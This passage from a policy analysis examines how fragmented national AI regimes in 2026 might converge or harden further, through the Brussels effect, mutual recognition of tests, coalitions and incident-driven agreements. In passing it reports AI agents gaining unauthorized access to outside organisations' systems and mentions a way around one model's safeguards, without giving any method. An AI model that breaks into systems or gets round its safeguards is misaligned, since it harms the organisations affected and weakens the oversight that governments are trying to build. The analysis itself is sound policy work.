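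3. Does protection depend on everyone's combined effort, on the least careful country or on the best single effort? One set of scenarios may need different answers for scams, published weights and safety research.
4. Could two countries both tighten their rules and leave developers unable to obey them both? If so, adding up strength counts a conflict as progress.
5. Would the planner choose a different policy in a strict, fragmented world than in a strict, coordinated one? A ministry deciding whether to hire more inspectors might do the same in both, and can merge the axes. A ministry deciding whether to rely on foreign test results can't.

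## What could end the fragmentation or deepen it

Strict, separate national regimes could change in at least five ways. Companies could follow the strictest rules everywhere, which would make the differences between regimes irrelevant. Regulators could accept each other's tests. Like-minded governments could align their laws. A serious incident could push rivals into an agreement. The differences could also harden until countries have separate products and markets. All five had some support in 2026, though much of it consisted of declarations.

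### Companies follow the strictest rules everywhere

Anu Bradford, the law professor who named the Brussels effect in 2012, set out its conditions. The market has to be too valuable to leave, and its authorities have to want strict rules and be able to enforce them. The rules have to depend on where the customer is, so that a company can't escape them by moving. Making one version of the product also has to be cheaper than making several. When these conditions are met, the company sells the strict version everywhere. It may also lobby its own government to adopt the same rules, because its local rivals haven't paid to comply, and other countries' laws then start to change too.

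The EU is a valuable market, and the AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model there, but it is less certain that the AI Office can enforce the Act with 36 people in its evaluation unit. In the earlier five-market example, the company would give up more of its earnings for a common version when separate versions were expensive. Rules about how a developer trains a model should spread more easily than rules about what a chatbot displays, because training separate models costs more than changing the display.

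| Rule | What companies did |
|---|---|
| EU rule on charging connectors | Apple changed every iPhone |
| US order against Fable 5 | Anthropic gave all users stricter safeguards |
| EU data protection law, new AI models | Meta held models back from Europe |
| EU Digital Markets Act (competition rules for large platforms), new AI features | Apple held features back from Europe |
| EU data protection law, TikTok's user data | TikTok is paying for separate protection of European data |
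| Chinese rules on content and data | Google and Meta left China |

Only the connector is a clear Brussels effect. The Fable case looks similar, but the demand came from Washington.

Companies may hold a product back because they expect waiting to save more than it costs. Suppose a market earns a company €200 million a year, so a month's delay costs about €17 million. Adapting the product would cost €40 million, but there is an even chance that the regulator will say no change is necessary. Waiting for the answer saves €20 million on average, so it is worthwhile if the answer takes one month but not if it takes two. This fits GovAI's finding that delays became rarer as regulators clarified the law. If the company then releases the original product, the delay hasn't spread any European rule to other countries.

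The better evidence for the Brussels effect concerns work on the model itself. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice, according to Chatham House. When a developer protects a model from theft or tests whether it could help someone build a weapon, people outside Europe benefit too. But California requires some similar work, and the leading developers did some of it before either law, so it's hard to attribute much of the change to the EU. Chatham House concludes that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI".

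It may be too early to judge whether the EU's AI Act will have a Brussels Effect, in which EU rules shape products and laws elsewhere. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung thought this was particularly likely among large American companies whose systems the Act classifies as high-risk. The EU has since postponed the Act's requirements for those systems to December 2027, so nobody has been able to test the prediction.

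Other governments have shown less interest in copying the Act. Chatham House reports that many potential imitators have given up on hard regulation, or turned to regional bodies or to deals with the United States and China. In Canada, for example, ministers under Justin Trudeau talked about the country being the first to introduce AI legislation. Evan Solomon, the AI minister under Trudeau's successor Mark Carney, took office promising not to "over-index" on regulation, according to the Canadian news site paNOW. South Korea passed a law resembling the EU's, but its maximum fine is about $20,000.

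Even a strong Brussels effect would leave China's content rules in place. It also couldn't close a gap in EU law, since companies can only apply abroad the rules that the EU has written.

### Regulators accept each other's tests

Mutual recognition usually starts when two regulators notice that both are paying for the same work. They agree on a method, test the same products and compare results. If the results match, each side inspects the other's laboratories. Neither changes its law to accept the other's results as its own until those inspections are done.

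Mutual recognition can take a long time. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but didn't put that part of the agreement into practice until they rewrote it in 2017. The American regulator then assessed the inspectorates of the EU's member states one by one, and finished in 2019. Both sides had decades of experience with factory inspections, whereas AI regulators still disagree about what a good test is.

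The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which leaders signed in Paris on 9 November 2026, is the closest thing to a first step towards ending the fragmentation. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also promise to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, build a public repository for them and work towards classifying incidents in the same way.

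These promises cover the early steps of mutual recognition, but no regulator has to accept another's result. Developers commit to follow standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", which allows a country to adopt a foreign standard but doesn't require it. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

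The list of signatories also has important gaps. The Dutch text names nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc had counted six countries and ten companies a day after the signing, so some governments probably joined late. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The list also includes no EU institution. The AI Office supervises frontier models for the whole bloc, and France's signature doesn't oblige it to accept a British test.

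A common framework would require much less negotiation than separate deals. Nine governments would need 36 bilateral agreements to cover every pair, instead of one shared agreement.

Mutual recognition can also let more dangerous models through, a drawback its supporters rarely mention. In the earlier example of three regulators that each caught 80 percent of dangerous models, all three missed one only 0.8 percent of the time. If two of them accept the first one's result, the chance of a miss rises to 20 percent. A developer could raise it further by choosing the most lenient tester. Requiring two independent tests would lower the chance from 20 percent to 4 percent and still spare the developer a third test.

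### Like-minded states align

Governments that share a concern about AI can act without waiting for the major powers. They usually begin with a joint statement and may then agree on standards and set up a body to apply them. They gain influence over developers if they make meeting the standards a condition of selling in their markets.

In September 2026, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries endorsed it, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. They ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI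 crosses certain capability thresholds.

So the monitoring body that the two countries back is, for now, only an idea to be explored. About 30 countries had signed by early November, according to the Slovak news site Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will make frontier safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027.

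Canada has a separate proposal, a Technology Stability Board. Carney raised it with other leaders, and Solomon reportedly discussed such a body with his counterparts (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). The next day, when reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). By 3 December he was more insistent, saying that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). Three European civil-society groups had by then asked EU leaders to back the board, according to Uuk.

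These ideas have broad support, but most supporters have no frontier developers of their own. Chatham House argues that these middle powers are reluctant to regulate the technology strictly because they fear losing access to it. Solomon once said that Canada wouldn't act alone if the United States and China weren't interested.

A coalition's influence depends on the size of its markets. In the five-market example, the three smallest countries together brought in too little to pay for a €400 million version. If the second-largest market joined them, the four would bring in €885 million and the company would build it. A coalition that included the whole EU could probably set terms for American developers, but one made up only of smaller states might lose access to the newest models because of its own rules.

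Von der Leyen's signature shows that the EU is interested, but the call doesn't mention the AI Act, the only frontier AI law that many of its signatories already share.

### A serious incident forces an agreement

A disaster can make doing nothing worse for leaders than giving up some freedom of action. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires states to warn others about nuclear accidents that could cross borders. They did not adopt a convention on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994. Governments can agree to share warnings more easily than they can agree to change how a rival runs its industry, so after an AI disaster they would probably also agree on warnings first and safety rules later.

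Governments saw a small example of this in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organisations. The Finnish and Norwegian call refers to AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September. China and the United States began talking about incidents the same week.

#### What governments signed and what they said

At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

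Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump had told the UN General Assembly two days earlier that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as ruling out autonomous systems for "major military actions". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work. Military use is a gap in all the national regimes, so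 even a vague understanding is welcome. But no inspector could check this one, and a government could decide for itself which actions were major.

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 for a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can control AI and notice when it goes wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
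- Independent experts can check developers' work.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month. The new compact has no agreed text yet, and it would be a change of direction for the G20, whose existing AI Prosperity Compact contains voluntary objectives on matters such as apprenticeships and training, according to the G20 Research Group.

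Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government plans to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law. If the talks drag on, Britain could end up with neither the agreement nor the law.

The EU has also renewed its push for a global pact since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Uuk, summarising the *Financial Times*, reports that Brussels hopes a weaker Trump will make agreement more likely. Von der Leyen called working with Congress an opportunity but said it would take time. Congress can't negotiate a treaty, and ratifying one takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress could more easily pass a domestic law, if it found the votes to override a veto. Such a law would give the United States strong rules without international coordination, bringing the world closer to the fragmented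 scenario.

| Initiative | In writing by 5 December 2026 | Still only spoken or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian call | A short text with about 30 countries behind it | The institution itself |
| Canada's Technology Stability Board | No founding agreement | Its members, powers and budget |
| US-China summit, September | An incident channel that both governments announced | What either side must report |
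| Paris Declaration | Promises by nine governments and nine companies | Any duty to accept another state's tests |
| US-China talks, November | No published explanation of how the military understanding would work | Human involvement in major military decisions |
| Manchester Compact | Four aims in a British press release | Everything else |
| EU push for a global pact | No published draft | Talks through the G7, the G20 and the UN |

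#### Whether agreement needs a disaster

Chatham House argues that a lasting international system may emerge only in response to a crisis, because the obstacles are structural. The United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights and training processes. International bodies have little power to enforce anything. Regulators know far less about the models than the companies do, and governments increasingly disagree about what counts as evidence.

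In the autumn of 2026 the United States and China announced an incident channel and talked about military AI, which doesn't fit Chatham House's earlier statement that rivalry had brought discussions on global AI governance to a "standstill". Chatham House's claim about binding agreements has held up better. None of the year's initiatives gives anyone the right to inspect a laboratory, and the United States announced tighter chip controls in the same week as the talks in Shenzhen.

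Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects a more gradual path towards a "regime complex", many overlapping institutions with different members, rather than a single global authority. Governments would start with non-binding declarations and norms, existing organisations would adopt these, and some would eventually become law. The Paris Declaration, the Finnish and Norwegian call and the G20 plan look a lot like the beginning of this process. The paper also warns of drawbacks, including gaps, duplication and states choosing whichever forum suits them best.

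The two views can be reconciled. Chatham House argues that governments agree when inaction would do them more political damage than coordination. A crisis makes inaction more damaging, while patient work on shared tests and incident definitions makes coordination less so. Suppose that incidents twice as severe are half as common, and that at present only a once-in-twenty-years disaster would be bad enough to force an agreement. If preparation halved the political damage from agreeing, an incident half as severe would be enough, and one would happen about every ten years. The Paris commitments could therefore be useful even if nobody enforces them.

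China's objection to inspections may also weaken as the technology changes. Ansari lists proof from secure hardware as a tool for international agreements. If a chip could show what software had run on it without revealing the model, a treaty might not need foreign inspectors to see the weights, though no government has yet relied on such a proof for its security.

The greater problem with waiting for a crisis is that a crisis can drive governments apart. In June the US government learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and responded by cutting off access for every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. A much worse incident might lead each state to seize control of its own laboratories and blame other states. Chernobyl led to cooperation partly because nobody thought the Soviet Union had caused it on purpose. After an AI-driven cyberattack, the first thing governments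 argue about could be whether a state had caused it on purpose.

### Differences harden into separate markets

Separation can begin when a government worries about depending on a foreign supplier. It pays for its own data centres, chips or models, which gives local suppliers a reason to defend local standards. Regulators write rules with those suppliers' products in mind. Foreign companies make a separate version or leave, and the separation becomes more expensive to reverse each year.

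In June 2026 the European Commission published a plan to reduce the bloc's dependence on American technology companies, and Canada followed with an AI sovereignty plan a day later (PYMNTS, *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan*, 2026). Carney warned that others could use foreign AI platforms against Canadians and noted that most of the data used in AI crosses the border (Associated Press, 2026). The June order against Mythos and Fable came about a week later and must have seemed to confirm his warning.

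The United States and China are moving apart faster. Bessent said there was a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own chips and software. Washington has meanwhile formed Pax Silica, a supply-chain coalition that Chatham House describes as built on economic and security interests instead of shared democratic values. Alignment within such a group could reduce the differences among its members while widening the gap with China.

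Cost is the main obstacle to complete separation. OpenAI's chief executive has projected that a single future training run could require $100 billion in capital, according to Chatham House, slightly more than the $98 billion China was on course to invest in AI in all of 2025. Very few states could pay for a frontier model of their own, so a split would more likely produce two large blocs than many separate national systems. Bessent also said that the US wanted to "de-risk" its relationship with China without decoupling the two economies.

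Outside China, there is little evidence of separate products for different markets. By early 2026 the leading American developers were releasing their public models in Europe and the United States at the same time. Sovereignty plans don't necessarily lead to separate safety rules, because a country can store its data at home and still accept a neighbour's test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks. Canada wants both its own data centres and an international safety board, and the Nordic and Baltic ministers adopted a statement on digital sovereignty at the same meeting where Norway announced its focus on frontier safety.

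### What fragmentation is good for

Ending fragmentation isn't always an improvement. The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists lost sovereignty and less room for regulatory experiments among the disadvantages of coordination. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compare a central international body with several separate ones. They accept that a central body would have more political power and be more efficient, but it could be slow and brittle, and it might have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. They warn that locking in an inadequate institution could be worse than fragmentation, and recommend watching whether the separate bodies organise themselves.

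Cihon, Maas and Kemp wrote about international institutions, not national laws, so their argument needs some adapting, but their point about brittleness applies well to both. If a single global regulator approves a dangerous model, no other regulator can refuse it, whereas separate regulators might make different mistakes.

The value of experiments depends on whether countries need one good rule or need all their rules to be good. Suppose five countries each write a different rule for the same problem, and each has a 30 percent chance of getting it right. If the others can copy whichever rule works, they need only one success:

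1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

A single common rule would have a 30 percent chance. But if one bad rule is enough to let the harm out, all five have to succeed:

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

Now the common rule is more than a hundred times as likely to work. The 83 percent figure probably overstates the benefit of experiments, because many countries base their laws on the same few models and so would tend to make the same mistakes.

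Countries can sensibly experiment with their own rules on chatbots for children, software that sorts job applications, and labels on AI-generated text. A bad rule in these areas mostly harms the country that adopts it, results appear within a few years, and countries have good reasons to want different rules. A common rule on political speech would do more harm than good, since the EU and China would never agree on its content.

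The case for letting countries experiment with their own rules is much weaker for published model weights, escaped AI agents and races between states. Other countries can't wait for the results of an experiment if the harm from its failure would reach them first. For these risks, a shared minimum standard that countries could exceed would keep most of the benefits of national choice.

Models on public sale fall between the two. Several independent checks are valuable here, so governments would benefit from sharing test results and incident reports without handing every decision to one regulator.

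### Signs to watch

Changes in what regulators and companies do are a better guide to whether fragmentation is easing or deepening than the number of signatures on a declaration. The Finnish and Norwegian call went from 20 countries to about 30 without any country taking on a new duty.

| What may be happening | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies follow EU rules everywhere | Developers apply EU-required safeguards to models they don't sell in Europe; other parliaments copy the Act's duties for frontier models | More late releases in Europe than the 11 percent that GovAI counted |
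| Regulators accept each other's tests | The AI Office closes a question because of a British or Korean test result | Regulators repeat tests whose results are already in the Paris repository |
| Like-minded states align | The signatories agree on a budget, inspectors and a condition for selling in their markets | More signatures and no draft agreement |
| An incident forces an agreement | China or the United States uses the new channel to warn the other before an incident becomes public | Governments respond with export bans or shutdown orders |
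| Markets separate | China issues a blocking order against a foreign AI rule; a developer trains separate models for different regions | Simultaneous releases continue after the AI Office imposes its first penalty |

Some of this evidence could arrive soon. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the Miami summit in mid-December. If they produce a detailed written version of the military understanding, that would go well beyond Bessent's interview. If the Commission opens its planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, the next few releases by American developers will show whether they respond by changing their models for everyone, changing them only for Europeans or holding them back from Europe.
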